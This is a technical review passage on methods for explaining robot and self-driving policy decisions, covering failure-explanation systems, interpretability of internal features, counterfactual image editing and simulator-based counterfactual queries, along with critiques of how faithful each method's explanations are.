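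In simulation, human evaluators accepted 88.4% of the explanations for execution failures and 84.2% for planning failures. Without the step-by-step check, they accepted 46.5% and 61.4%. The simulator supplied perfect object detection, so these scores measure how well GPT-4 reasons from an accurate record. Results were slightly worse with real recordings, where the software made perception errors. Without sound, accuracy on execution failures fell by around 20%. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), which describes a later system that narrates a robot's experience, used REFLECT as a baseline on a robot with no microphone, which put REFLECT at a disadvantage.

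An explanation of why a task failed may not explain why the robot acted as it did. REFLECT comes closest to explaining a robot's decision when the plan is at fault, because the robot was following that plan. When the robot drops a pot, REFLECT identifies an event rather than a decision. The real-world recordings could not have tested whether it explains a policy's decisions, because a person was operating the arm remotely to imitate a policy.

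*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay et al., 2024) trained a VLM to explain failures from images of the run, without a text summary. Software generated the training examples by taking successful demonstrations in simulation and introducing one of seven faults, such as leaving the gripper open, turning it to the wrong angle or swapping the target object. Because each fault was introduced deliberately, the software could fill in the correct explanation from a template. This produced 49,000 examples from 79 tasks. The trained model beat the next best, GPT-4o with examples in its prompt, by 10.3% on average across several measures and datasets, including failures of real robots.

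Every training explanation in *AHA* therefore names a real fault in the robot's motion, but not what caused it in the policy. "The gripper rotated to the wrong angle" could describe a policy that misjudged the direction of a handle or one that learned the wrong rotation from its demonstrations. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) instead criticizes training on a fixed set of failure types, which it says essentially reduces explanation to classification. Its own model gives open-ended explanations. The paper also warns that text summaries can lose the fine visual details that reveal subtle failures.

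Other recent methods provide more than a cause. The VLM in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) still chooses from four failure types, but adds a correction that a robot controller can use, such as a change in position. This makes the diagnosis easier to check, since someone can apply the correction and see whether the robot succeeds. *ProTracer* (2026) combines an existing VLM with the robot's measurements of its own body to find when a run first went wrong. Timing helps separate a cause from its consequences, as with the pot that fell eight seconds before anyone needed it.

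### Checking a sentence against a picture

A robot can also show its explanation as a diagram of the objects it detected, drawn over the camera image. Pramanick and Rossi (2024), in *Multimodal Coherent Explanation Generation of Robot Failures*, found that the written explanation and the diagram don't always match. In one case, a robot failed to turn on a television. According to the written explanation, generated with REFLECT's method, the robot couldn't locate the remote control. The diagram showed that the robot had located it under a book.

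Pramanick and Rossi labelled 260 examples from REFLECT's dataset and found contradictions in 29 of them, about 11%, although human experts wrote some of the sentences. They then trained a classifier to decide whether a diagram supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. It scored 0.87 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. On types of task absent from its training data, it scored 0.59.

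If the diagram doesn't support the sentence, the system looks for a diagram from another moment that does. If the two contradict each other, it replaces the sentence with a template saying that the robot failed because it could not perform a certain action at a certain time. This removes the contradiction but also most of the explanation. Agreement between the sentence and the diagram is weak evidence that they are true, because both come from the same record. If the object detector had missed the remote control, both would have indicated that it was not visible.

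### Using the robot's own modules

Some robots consist of separate modules for jobs such as planning and navigation. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each module of a TIAGo home-assistance robot its own explainer. For example, a language model reads the navigation logs, while a causal model explains why a request for human help failed. Another explainer ranks the ingredients that led the robot to recommend a particular pizza. When a user asks a question, a selector first checks whether a module failed or the plan was invalid, and if so calls the matching explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the question.

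Love and colleagues staged 20 situations, such as blocking the robot's path or leaving the robot plugged into its charger. They varied the task and the question to get 180 explanations from each of three methods. Three of the authors scored the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Method | Found the root cause | Included incorrect facts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
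| HEXAR, one selected explainer | 97% | 7% | 1.7 seconds |
| All five explainers, merged by a language model | 92% | 32% | 10.1 seconds |
| One language model reading all the logs | 73% | 28% | 7.9 seconds |

Merged explanations from all five explainers identified nearly as many causes as HEXAR but added many false ones. When the robot could not drive because it was charging, HEXAR gave that as the reason. The merged explanation also gave this reason but falsely added that the plan was wrong because the robot skipped the kitchen. The planning explainer tended to report a fault whenever the system called it. The extra information made the explanation worse here because most of it was irrelevant.

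The selector chose the right module in 179 of 180 cases, though each situation had been designed around one module. Failures that involve several modules at once would be a harder test. The modules' logs are tied fairly directly to the robot's decision. For example, if the navigation software blocks driving while the charger is connected, its log records the condition that stopped the robot. A VLA that maps images directly to motions has no such modules to consult.

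An ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations with logical rules for deriving new facts, gives the language model even less freedom. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to compare runs in which a robot and a person inspected metal drive cases. Software recorded each run's duration, the number of inspections and the number of times the robot was unsure. It marked a run as typical if all three values fell within the narrowest ranges that covered at least 68% of the runs. The rules might conclude that a run with 12 inspections in 28.20 time units was faster than one with 18 in 40.35, and that the robot was unsure less often, and the language model only rewords these conclusions.

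Across 153 pairs of runs, rewording cut the most detailed comparisons from an average of 1,789 words to 132. To check whether the rewording preserved the meaning, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in the two versions, and they report a similarity of 0.79 out of 1. This check can miss serious errors such as a reversed comparison, because it would score "Plan X is shorter than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is shorter than Plan X" as identical.

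The explanations compare what happened in two runs but don't give the reason for a choice. The experimenters made the runs differ partly by changing how confident the robot had to be before it accepted its own inspection. A stricter threshold makes the robot ask for help more often, which raises the cost. The explanation includes the higher cost but not the threshold that led to it.

### Reading the policy's internal features

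When a VLA has no separate modules, the remaining option is to look inside the network. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) broke the internal activity of several VLAs into features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Their software names a feature after a fact, such as "gripper near the bowl", only if that fact holds at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, including in runs not used to choose the name.

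Suppose a robot's gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. An observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If the feature for closing the gripper is active but the feature for being near the bowl is not, the method reports that the policy decided to close too early. A language model then writes the explanation from a list of named features and is not allowed to mention any others.

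To check that the features influence the robot, Ahmed and colleagues forced individual features to stay active in simulation. For 12 of 14 motion features in OpenVLA, this made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In π0.5, another VLA, forcing on the feature for movement in one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. That feature affected the motion, but in the opposite way to what its name suggests.

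This is stronger evidence of a link to the policy than any of the text records provide, yet the explanations often misidentified the failure. For OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about things like grasping and motion matched the record of features. But the language model named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these errors to the limited set of named concepts. The method may also miss the cause of a failure, because it picks out the features that contributed most to its failure alarm, and the feature that best predicts a failure isn't necessarily the one that caused it.

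### One model for the action and the sentence

A single network can also produce the action and the sentence together. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM of about 3 billion parameters on recordings of an arm pushing coloured blocks around a table. Given a long-term goal, such as making a smiley face out of the blocks, the model outputs a sentence like "move the blue cube towards blue triangle" and the numbers for the next movement. The sentence describes what the robot will do next but doesn't explain why.

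Wulff and colleagues tried both orders. If the action comes first, the sentence can't affect it, but the network has the action available when it writes the sentence:

policy(z, a | o) = policy(z | a, o) × policy(a | o)

The movements were slightly closer to the expert's when the action came first. Their directional similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, was 0.04 with the action first and 0.01 with the sentence first. Adding a sentence sometimes helped more than changing the order. In the coarsest of three number formats, similarity rose from 0.01 with actions alone to 0.15 with both. In another comparison, adding the sentence made the movements slightly worse. All of these similarities are low, and the tests compared outputs with recordings without running the policy on a robot.

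As with reasoning traces, training scores the text and the action separately, and Wulff and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the text will match the action.

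## Counterfactual examples made by editing the scene

A counterfactual example avoids the problem of matching words to actions because it consists of two runs of the policy itself. A person sees the camera image on which the robot stopped, next to an edited copy on which the same policy keeps driving. This doesn't require a second model to infer the policy's reasons, but it does require other software to edit the image, and the edit may change more than intended.

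### Edit, rerun and compare

Making a counterfactual example takes four steps:

1. Choose something in the scene to change, such as an object, its position or its colour.
2. Produce a copy of the camera image with that change and no other.
3. Run the policy on the original and on the copy. Keep the instruction, the record of past motion and any random starting numbers the same.
4. Repeat with other changes, and keep the smallest one that changes the action.

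Suppose the stopped robot's camera shows a person 1.5 metres ahead, a half-closed door and a bucket by the wall. Software edits the scene in five ways and records the speed the policy outputs for each.

| Edit | Speed on the edited image |
|---|---|
| Repaint a patch of bare wall in the same colour | 0 m/s |
| Remove the bucket | 0 m/s |
| Open the door fully | 0 m/s |
| Remove the person | 1 m/s |
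| Move the person half a metre further away | 1 m/s |

The last two edits change the action. Moving the person half a metre is the smaller change, so the image with the person 2 metres away is the explanation. Unlike the image without the person, it also shows that distance matters. The repainted wall is a control, because image editors can leave slight traces wherever they make changes. If those traces were enough to set the robot moving, the other results would be weak evidence that the person affects the action.

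The zeros are only weak evidence that an object doesn't matter. The robot stays still when the door opens, but the person is still in its way. To find out whether the door matters too, an experimenter has to remove the person and then vary the door. Even ten objects can be removed in 1,023 combinations, so practical methods either try only a few edits or guide their search.

Searches for a counterfactual edit usually follow the gradient, which shows how the policy's output would respond to a small change in each input. Changing individual pixels this way tends to produce adversarial perturbations. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) argues that useful explanations differ from these perturbations because their changes mean something to a person. The search therefore has to consider only meaningful changes. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*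 (2021) covers an early search of this kind by Li and colleagues, who looked for objects whose removal changes "Stop" to "Go".

### The PR2 and the missing cube

In *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020) looked for edits that would let a robot succeed. Their PR2, a two-armed research robot, moved its left hand from one object to the next until it reached a red cube. If the gap to the next object was larger than a set distance, the hand stayed where it was and the task failed.

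They trained a generator, a network that takes the image of a failed run and outputs an altered version. Training minimised a weighted sum of three penalties:

loss = 0.8 × (size of the change) + 0.1 × (lack of realism) + 0.1 × (distance by which the arm falls short)

A second network, trained to tell altered images from real ones, supplied the realism penalty. The last penalty needed a gradient, which the robot's controller could not provide because it used conventional image processing, such as edge detection, to find objects. Smith and Ramamoorthy therefore trained a neural network to imitate the controller. This carries the same risk as Zhang and colleagues' decision tree, since the copy might respond to an edit that the controller would ignore.

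In one failed run, the hand reached a blue cube but the gap to the red one was too wide. The generator painted a green cube into the gap. Smith and Ramamoorthy then placed a real green cube there and ran the real controller, and the hand reached its target. This is an unusually good check because it shows that the original controller responds to the change as its copy did, even when the cube is real rather than painted. The evidence covers only a handful of scenes, but the driving studies below rely on recorded images and have no equivalent test.

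The realism penalty keeps edited scenes close to the training data, where the controller's response is more meaningful, but it also excludes explanations that lie outside that data. A second experiment, with a simulated wheeled robot on an oil platform, showed this drawback. The controller predicted the robot's positions over the next five seconds from an overhead view, and the search looked for a scene in which the robot would take a different route. In one scene, a green barrier stood in the way. A barrier on the right side alone would have fitted the desired route, but no demonstration had contained one, so the penalty ruled it out. The search instead produced two barriers with a gap between them, which brought the predicted route closer to the desired one without matching it.

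Smith and Ramamoorthy also used the search to compare three controllers that tolerated similar amounts of random noise in the image. The controller trained without obstacles did worst. It needed larger edits, which still left the robot further from the desired route, because it had never learned to respond to obstacles.

### STEEX and OCTET

Street scenes contain many more things that might matter. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, limited the search by keeping the layout of the scene fixed. They explained a classifier that takes a driving image and outputs "move forward" or "stop". The method works as follows:

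1. A segmentation network assigns every pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree.
2. An encoder describes the appearance of each class in the image with a list of numbers, its code.
3. A generator redraws the image from the pixel classes and the codes.
4. Software adjusts the codes in 100 small steps, following the gradient towards the opposite decision.

With S for the pixel classes, z for the codes, G for the generator, M for the classifier and y′ for the opposite decision, the last step solves

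minimise −log M(y′ | G(S, z)) + 0.3 × Σ ‖z_c − z_c⁰‖²

where the sum runs over the classes c and z_c⁰ is the original code. The first term rewards a changed decision and the second keeps the appearance close to the original.

The search changed the decision more than 99.5% of the time, often by altering a traffic light or the brake lights of the car ahead. A user can also restrict the search to one class of object. In one scene, the unrestricted search turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of a stopped car. When the search could change only the traffic light, the decision still became "move forward", even though the stopped car still blocked the way. Adding a green gleam to a building's façade could also change the decision to "move forward", and a red gleam could change it to "stop".

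The success rate shows that the search works, but not that its explanations are good, since adversarial searches also change nearly every decision. The gleam on the façade is close to an adversarial example because a driver would ignore it, even though a person can see it.

Because the layout is fixed, Jacob and colleagues' method can't show that a car was too close or that a pedestrian should not have been there. Each class also has only one code, so all the cars tend to change together. Redrawing can also slightly alter regions that the search was supposed to leave unchanged. It is fairest to compare the edited image with a redrawn version of the original, because comparing it with the photograph mixes the effects of the edit with redrawing errors.

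*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) allows objects to move. Its generator builds each scene from up to 40 ellipses, or "blobs", which it learns to associate with objects without labels. Five numbers set a blob's position, size, shape and angle, and a further list sets its appearance, so the gradient can move a car as easily as recolour it. An object disappears if its blob's size falls to zero or below, and a blob that was absent can become a new object.

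The search first adjusts the blobs until the image drawn from them looks like the photograph and causes similar activity inside the classifier, which helps to preserve the original decision. It then changes the blobs to reverse that decision. The distance penalty adds up the absolute changes in the blobs' numbers, which favours altering a few objects over altering all of them slightly.

In one scene, the classifier predicted that the car could go left. Moving the parked cars on the left closer reversed this decision, as did moving a single yellow car or adding a double line to the road. In another scene, the classifier did not output "stop" even though the car in front appeared to be braking. It output "stop" once the search moved that car closer and made its brake lights clearer. Adding brake lights elsewhere had the same effect, which Zemni and colleagues had not expected.

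They also tested whether the counterfactual images helped people find a fault. They trained a classifier so that cars on the left side of the road, as well as the right, could affect whether it allowed a right turn. Twenty participants saw images, decisions and counterfactuals, and another 20 saw only the images and decisions. On new images, participants who had seen counterfactuals predicted the classifier's output correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the others, which is close to chance. When describing the classifier, 13 of the 20 who had seen counterfactuals mentioned the left side, and nobody in the other group did. The counterfactuals therefore helped people find the fault, but seven of the 20 who saw them still missed it.

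Both methods explain classifiers that judge which manoeuvres are possible. A driving policy outputs a path, so the experimenter must also decide how much the path has to change before it counts as a different action.

### Edits proposed by a vision-language model

General-purpose image editors can now follow written instructions, so researchers no longer need to train a generator for each kind of scene. A VLM can look at the image and propose an edit, which the editor then renders. This works with any policy that accepts an image, because it needs no gradients. (Researchers have also painted hazards onto roads to test a planner trained with a method called Pinocchio, and used cruder changes, such as blur and occlusion, on Alpamayo-R1.)

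*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) applied such a pipeline to a planner with no language model. The planner takes one front-camera image, four seconds of past motion and a route command (straight, left or right). It generates 50 possible paths for the next five seconds and chooses the one with the best predicted score.

For each scene, an object detector lists the visible objects. A VLM then proposes at most one edit from a list of ten, such as turning a green light red, removing a pedestrian or adding a stop sign. Its instructions favour plausible edits, for example adding a pedestrian only where there is a crosswalk. An image editor renders the change, and the planner runs again with the same past motion and route command.

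From 1,000 scenes, the pipeline produced 615 edited images. The most common edits turned a green light red (193), added a pedestrian (145) or turned a red light green (95). In one example, a red light changed the planned path from driving forward to a full stop. In another, an added stop sign shortened the path. These two examples don't establish how often the planner responded correctly. The pipeline tries only one edit per scene, so it can show that the planner responds to a traffic light but not the smallest change that would have altered the planned path.

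Some edits went wrong. In one image, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. If the planner brakes on that image, the sign may not be the reason. In another, the new pedestrian stood on a sidewalk away from the car's path, so there was little reason to brake. Gagvani and colleagues also list as a failure an image in which a clear stop sign barely shortened the path. But that edit worked, and the planner's weak response is what a safety engineer would want to find. Excluding such images would make the planner look more sensitive to stop signs than it is.

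The planner's other inputs may explain some weak responses. Gagvani and colleagues combined 9,000 images with different route commands and past motions and measured the variation in the planner's internal features. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the route command and past motion.

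Holding past motion fixed is necessary to isolate the effect of the image, but it can create an implausible situation. Suppose a car has been crawling behind a van for four seconds. If the editor removes the van, the planner receives an image of an empty road and the past motion of a car stuck in traffic. It may plan to keep crawling because slow cars in its training data usually stayed slow. The experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the van didn't matter.

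Gagvani and colleagues also looked for the features inside the planner that connect a red light to braking. They used the same general technique as Ahmed and colleagues, which breaks internal activity into features that are mostly inactive. A feature that makes the planner brake for red lights should become more active when the light turns red, and amplifying it artificially should increase braking. For edits that should make the car stop, these two effects had matching signs in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The two effects had a correlation of 0.172, so each accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues call the effects moderate in size, which overstates them. The edits clearly affect the features, but this is poor evidence that the same features produce the braking.

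*SparseWAM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used four fixed instructions instead of a VLM. Its planner predicts both the car's path and how the scene will develop, and compresses each camera frame into 16 vectors to do so quickly. The paper used edited images to check whether those vectors preserve what matters for driving.

They selected 400 daytime images with a vehicle 5 to 30 metres ahead and 400 with an open road. The editor removed the vehicle from the first group and added a pedestrian to the second. It also made night-time and rainy versions of the first group, which gave 400 image pairs for each of the four edits. With z(x) for the encoder's output on image x, they measured the relative shift

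S = ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖ / ‖z(x)‖

and compared their encoder with two general-purpose vision models, DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2.1, and the encoder of a video generator, Wan2.2.

| Encoder | Average shift, vehicle or pedestrian edits | Average shift, night or rain edits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.297 | 0.692 | 0.43 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.189 | 0.551 | 0.34 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.206 | 1.061 | 0.19 |
| SparseWAM | 0.736 | 0.520 | 1.41 |

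SparseWAM's encoder was the only one that responded more to the objects than to the light and weather, even though a pedestrian occupies far fewer pixels than nightfall changes. But Yang and colleagues did not use the edited pairs to measure changes in the planned path. The encoder's vectors might shift a great deal when a pedestrian appears, even if the car doesn't brake. A higher ratio of object response to light and weather response also isn't always better, because a careful driver slows down on a wet road.

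Yang and colleagues warn that image editing can fail silently, for example by leaving part of a vehicle visible or changing the road layout. Two annotators inspected every edited image and rejected 1.82% of the first attempts, or about 29 of 1,600. The rate was probably low because the instructions were simple and suited to the images. A pipeline that chooses its own edits for arbitrary street scenes is likely to fail more often. Even careful inspection can miss traces that a neural network detects, so a control such as the repainted wall is still worth running.

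### What else should change with the object

Even with a perfect editor, one change to a scene can require others. If the editor removes the person from the corridor, it should also remove their shadow, or the image will show a physically impossible scene and the robot may stop for the shadow. It is harder to decide whether a ceiling light that was on when the person was there should stay on.

Pan and Bareinboim (2024) proved in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that images and their labels almost never determine how an image would look if one of its features were different. In their example, the older people in a set of photographs are mostly men. Software that makes a young woman look older may also make her look male, because age and gender are correlated in the data. The photographs also don't determine how likely her hair is to turn grey.

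The corridor light presents the same problem. Suppose it is on in 90% of recorded images with a person and in 30% of those without. A motion sensor could produce this pattern, but so could a timer that keeps the light on during working hours, when most people use the corridor. Removing the person should sometimes turn off a light with a sensor, but never one with a timer. The recordings and labels could be identical in both cases.

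Pan and Bareinboim's second result is that knowing the causal relationships is still not enough. Suppose the light does have a motion sensor, and nothing else links it to people. It is on 90% of the time when a person is present and 30% of the time when the corridor is empty, so in any particular image it might have been on without the person. The light would be on both with and without a person in at least 90% + 30% − 100% = 20% of situations, and in at most 30%. Dividing these bounds by 90% gives the share of lit images with a person in which the light should stay on after the person is removed, which is 22% to 33%. More recordings of the same kind would not narrow this range or identify the images.

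As an alternative, Pan and Bareinboim propose methods that approximate the counterfactual image and guarantee consistency only for the features a user cares about, such as a door that must stay half-closed. The methods still need a description of which features affect which others.

Some conclusions from an edited image hold despite the proof. "The policy outputs 1 metre per second on this image" is true however the image was made, and anyone with the policy can check it. "The robot would have driven on if nobody had been there" also depends on what the camera would have recorded in the real corridor. If the policy actually stops for the light, the robot will still stop when an editor removes the person but leaves the light on, and will move if the editor also turns the light off. Editing the person and the light separately would show which of them the policy responds to, but not whether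 the light would have been on without the person.

### Testing the explanation a model gives

An explanation in words can also supply the edit. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, treat a VLM's own explanation as a hypothesis about what its answer depends on. If the VLM cites an object, changing that object should change the answer. The test has four stages:

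1. The VLM answers a question about an image and then explains its answer.
2. A language model extracts a feature that the explanation cites and writes an instruction to change it.
3. An image editor changes that feature by inpainting, which redraws part of the image, and should leave the rest alone.
4. The VLM answers and explains again using the edited image, and a language model scores the result.

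The Prediction Change Score (PCS) is 1 if the new answer is consistent with the edit and 0 otherwise. The NLE Concept Consistency score (NCC, where NLE stands for natural language explanation) is 1 if the new explanation reflects the change. For an explanation with k cited features, the Counterfactual Consistency Score is

CCS = (1/k) × Σ PCS_i × NCC_i

so a feature counts only if both the answer and the explanation change as they should. Ding and colleagues tested one feature per question.

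In one example, a VLM dated a street photograph to the 1950s because of the cars. After the editor replaced them with cars from the late 1990s, the VLM answered "1990s" and cited a car from that decade, so it scored 1. In another, a VLM identified a sport as rugby because of the oval ball. The instruction was to replace the ball with a round football, but the VLM still answered "rugby" and cited an oval ball, so it scored 0.

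Ding and colleagues tested five VLMs on 120 questions about everyday photographs.

| Model | PCS | NCC | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL-7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |

The best of these models failed about a third of the tests. The models differed more in their explanations than in their answers. When Gemini's answer changed correctly, its explanation also changed correctly about 95% of the time, compared with about 73% for Llama.

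The ranking depends partly on which language model writes the edits and scores the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did this and 0.555 when Qwen3-235B did, a drop as large as its lead over the second-placed model. Switching the image editor changed scores by no more than 0.03.

The scoring model also works from text alone (the editing instruction, the answers and the explanations) and does not receive the edited image. Undetected editing failures therefore lower the VLM's score. If the editor had failed to replace the rugby ball, a VLM that correctly reported an oval ball would still have scored 0.

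A low score doesn't always mean that the explanation is wrong. A VLM might recognise rugby from both the ball and the goalposts, and reasonably give the same answer after the ball changes, even though the ball contributed to its original answer. A high score is better evidence, because it shows that the answer depends on the cited feature. But it can't show that the explanation influenced the answer, since the VLM wrote the explanation afterwards.

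Ding and colleagues did not test robots. In the corridor example, an equivalent test would start with the explanation "I stopped because a person is ahead", edit the person out of the image and run the policy again. The first score would be 1 if the robot drove on. Software could determine this from the robot's speed, without a language model. The second score would be 1 if the new explanation no longer mentioned a person. The test would be harder for a policy that uses video, because the editor would have to remove the person consistently from every frame. If it missed a few frames, the person would repeatedly appear and vanish in the video.

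## Counterfactuals stated in words: other actions and their consequences

A robot can also describe an alternative action and its consequence in a sentence, without any edited images. A self-driving car that slowed down behind a bicycle might say, "If I had kept my speed, I would have hit the cyclist." People often explain their own driving this way.

This sentence makes a different kind of claim from the counterfactuals in the corridor. "I would have driven on had the person been 2 metres away" changes the situation and states what the policy would have done. The cyclist sentence changes the action and states what would have happened next. With x for the situation and a′ for the other action, the two claims concern

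policy(x′), the action in a changed situation
outcome(x, a′), the result of a changed action

Anyone with the policy can check a claim about what it would have done by running it. Checking a claim about what would have happened as a result requires a prediction of how everything else on the road would have moved. Suppose the car was travelling at 10 metres per second, 15 metres behind a cyclist riding at 4 metres per second. At those speeds, the gap would have closed in 2.5 seconds. But if the cyclist was going to turn into a side street after 2 seconds, the car would not have hit them.

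Even a true sentence of this kind can be a bad explanation. The car might have slowed for a red light further on, and its policy might not have responded to the cyclist at all. It would still be true that the car would have hit the cyclist if it had kept its speed, but that would not be why it slowed down.

Some systems use a simulator or a causal model to compute an alternative action and its consequence, then describe them in words. Others have a language model write both without computing either.

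### Questioning a simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that computes counterfactual alternatives in traffic scenarios. When a user asks a question such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?", a language model receives a text description of the traffic and queries a simulator. In this example, the model used three of the four kinds of query.

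| Query | Effect | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| what | Looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time | Vehicle 1 was moving right, into vehicle 0's lane |
| remove | Reruns the scene without a vehicle | Without vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane |
| whatif | Reruns the scene with a vehicle forced to do something else | If vehicle 0 keeps its lane, safety, separation and efficiency get worse |
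| add | Reruns the scene with an extra vehicle | Not used |

AXIS can check claims about the situation by changing it with "remove", and claims about the action by changing it with "whatif". After each answer, the language model writes a provisional explanation and chooses its next query. It may continue for up to ten rounds, but most models stopped earlier, after about five on average. The final explanation was that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1's earlier lane change had blocked its path and slowed it down.

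When GPT-4.1 explained the same manoeuvre without the simulator, it wrote that vehicle 1 had moved ahead, "creating space". In fact, vehicle 1 had cut in and slowed sharply to turn right. The simulator's answers make this mistake much less likely, but the language model can still make claims that those answers don't support. In the example, it looked up that a third vehicle was yielding, then wrote that this vehicle had no influence. To establish this, it should have removed the vehicle and rerun the scene.

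The evaluation used ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles and up to three questions about each. In five scenarios everyone drove sensibly, in two another vehicle behaved irrationally, and in three a building or vehicle hid something relevant. Claude 3.5, a language model, stood in for human participants. It rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's explanation. It also used the explanations to predict the vehicle's goal and its next action.

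| Model | Correctness, without and with AXIS | Goal predictions correct | Action predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 59%, 73% | 59%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 50%, 73% | 59%, 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 45%, 64% | 27%, 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 55%, 68% | 59%, 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 50%, 50% | 59%, 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, but the comparison favours AXIS. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the explanation from the round that the judge scored highest on correctness and preference combined, while the models without AXIS had only one attempt. Picking the best of several attempts would probably raise correctness somewhat even if the simulator contributed nothing.

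The prediction results are mixed. With no explanation, the judge predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions correctly. Llama's explanations lowered action accuracy to 27% without AXIS and raised it to 64% with AXIS. For three of the other models, AXIS made action predictions slightly or moderately worse. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, in which case GPT-4.1's improvement from 59% to 73% would be three more correct answers. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models mentioned so many causes that they confused the judge.

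AXIS did badly when another driver behaved irrationally or a vehicle was hidden, because the language models did not send the simulator the right queries. They seemed to assume that everyone follows the rules, so they never had the simulator make a vehicle break them. In one scenario with a hidden vehicle, a car stops because a vehicle with priority has stopped for no visible reason, which suggests that something is coming from behind a building. The models either missed this cause or treated every other vehicle as hidden, although their instructions mentioned that hidden vehicles might be present.

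The simulator also has to reproduce how each vehicle makes decisions. This was practical in the experiments because the vehicles moved in two dimensions and chose their routes with standard search algorithms. To explain a VLA this way, the simulator would have to generate realistic camera images and run the VLA on them at every step. A simpler model that imitates the VLA would need less computation, but it could react differently from the VLA when a vehicle is removed.

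### Behaviour trees

For some robots, software can derive the alternative decision from the control program. One such program is a behaviour tree, an explicit tree of conditions and actions that the robot's software runs through repeatedly, from left to right. Each node returns "success", "failure" or "running". A "sequence" node succeeds only if all its children succeed, and a "fallback" node runs its children in turn until one doesn't fail.

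*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) gives the example of a robot that runs memory exercises. The robot shows the user a sequence of symbols to reproduce from memory. After a wrong answer, it ends the task. A caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence instead. The robot answers that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower.

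A small tree could produce this behaviour. Suppose a fallback node has two children. The first is a sequence that checks whether frustration is at most 0.7 and, if so, repeats the symbols. The second ends the task. At 0.8 the check fails, so the first child fails and the robot ends the task, whereas at 0.7 the robot repeats the symbols.

Software finds such answers in three steps:

1. It builds a causal model, a graph of which quantities affect which others, from the structure of the tree and from what the designers know about the robot's surroundings.
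2. It takes a question of the form "why A and not B?", here "why end the task and not repeat the sequence?"
3. It searches for changes to the model that would produce B. For each one, it sets a variable to a new value, ignores whatever normally determines that variable, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

As with edited images, changing one thing may require changing others, and the third step handles this. If high frustration also makes the robot speak more slowly, and the designers have included this effect in the model, lowering frustration changes the speaking speed too.

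The robot also stores earlier states and decisions, so it can trace a decision to something that happened several steps before, and people can ask follow-up questions. For example, a caregiver who learns that frustration was 0.8 will probably want to know what raised it.

Love and colleagues tested the method on simulated trees, including the memory exercise, and report that it produced correct explanations in real time. They contrast it with giving a language model the tree and its current state in a prompt. A language model accepts questions in ordinary language, but nothing guarantees that its answer matches the tree's logic.

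The causal method's guarantee is only as good as its causal model. If a camera system estimated the user's frustration level, the explanation may be correct about the tree even though the user was calm. The method also does not predict whether repeating the symbols would have helped the user. A VLA has no tree to convert into a causal model, so it would need a different method.

### A driving model that criticises its own plan

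Peng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual VLA*, built a driving model that writes about alternatives without computing them. The researchers, from NVIDIA, UCLA and Stanford, call the model CF-VLA. One example of its reasoning traces takes place at a roundabout:

1. The model drafts a plan in meta-actions with start and end times. The draft tells the car to accelerate towards the roundabout.
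2. It considers what would follow from the draft. A pedestrian is crossing, so accelerating risks a collision.
3. It revises the meta-actions. The car should now decelerate and wait.
4. It outputs a path based on the revised plan.

The model can skip the second and third steps if the draft seems good enough. The plan covers 6.4 seconds and is based on two seconds of video from two front cameras, along with the car's recent motion.

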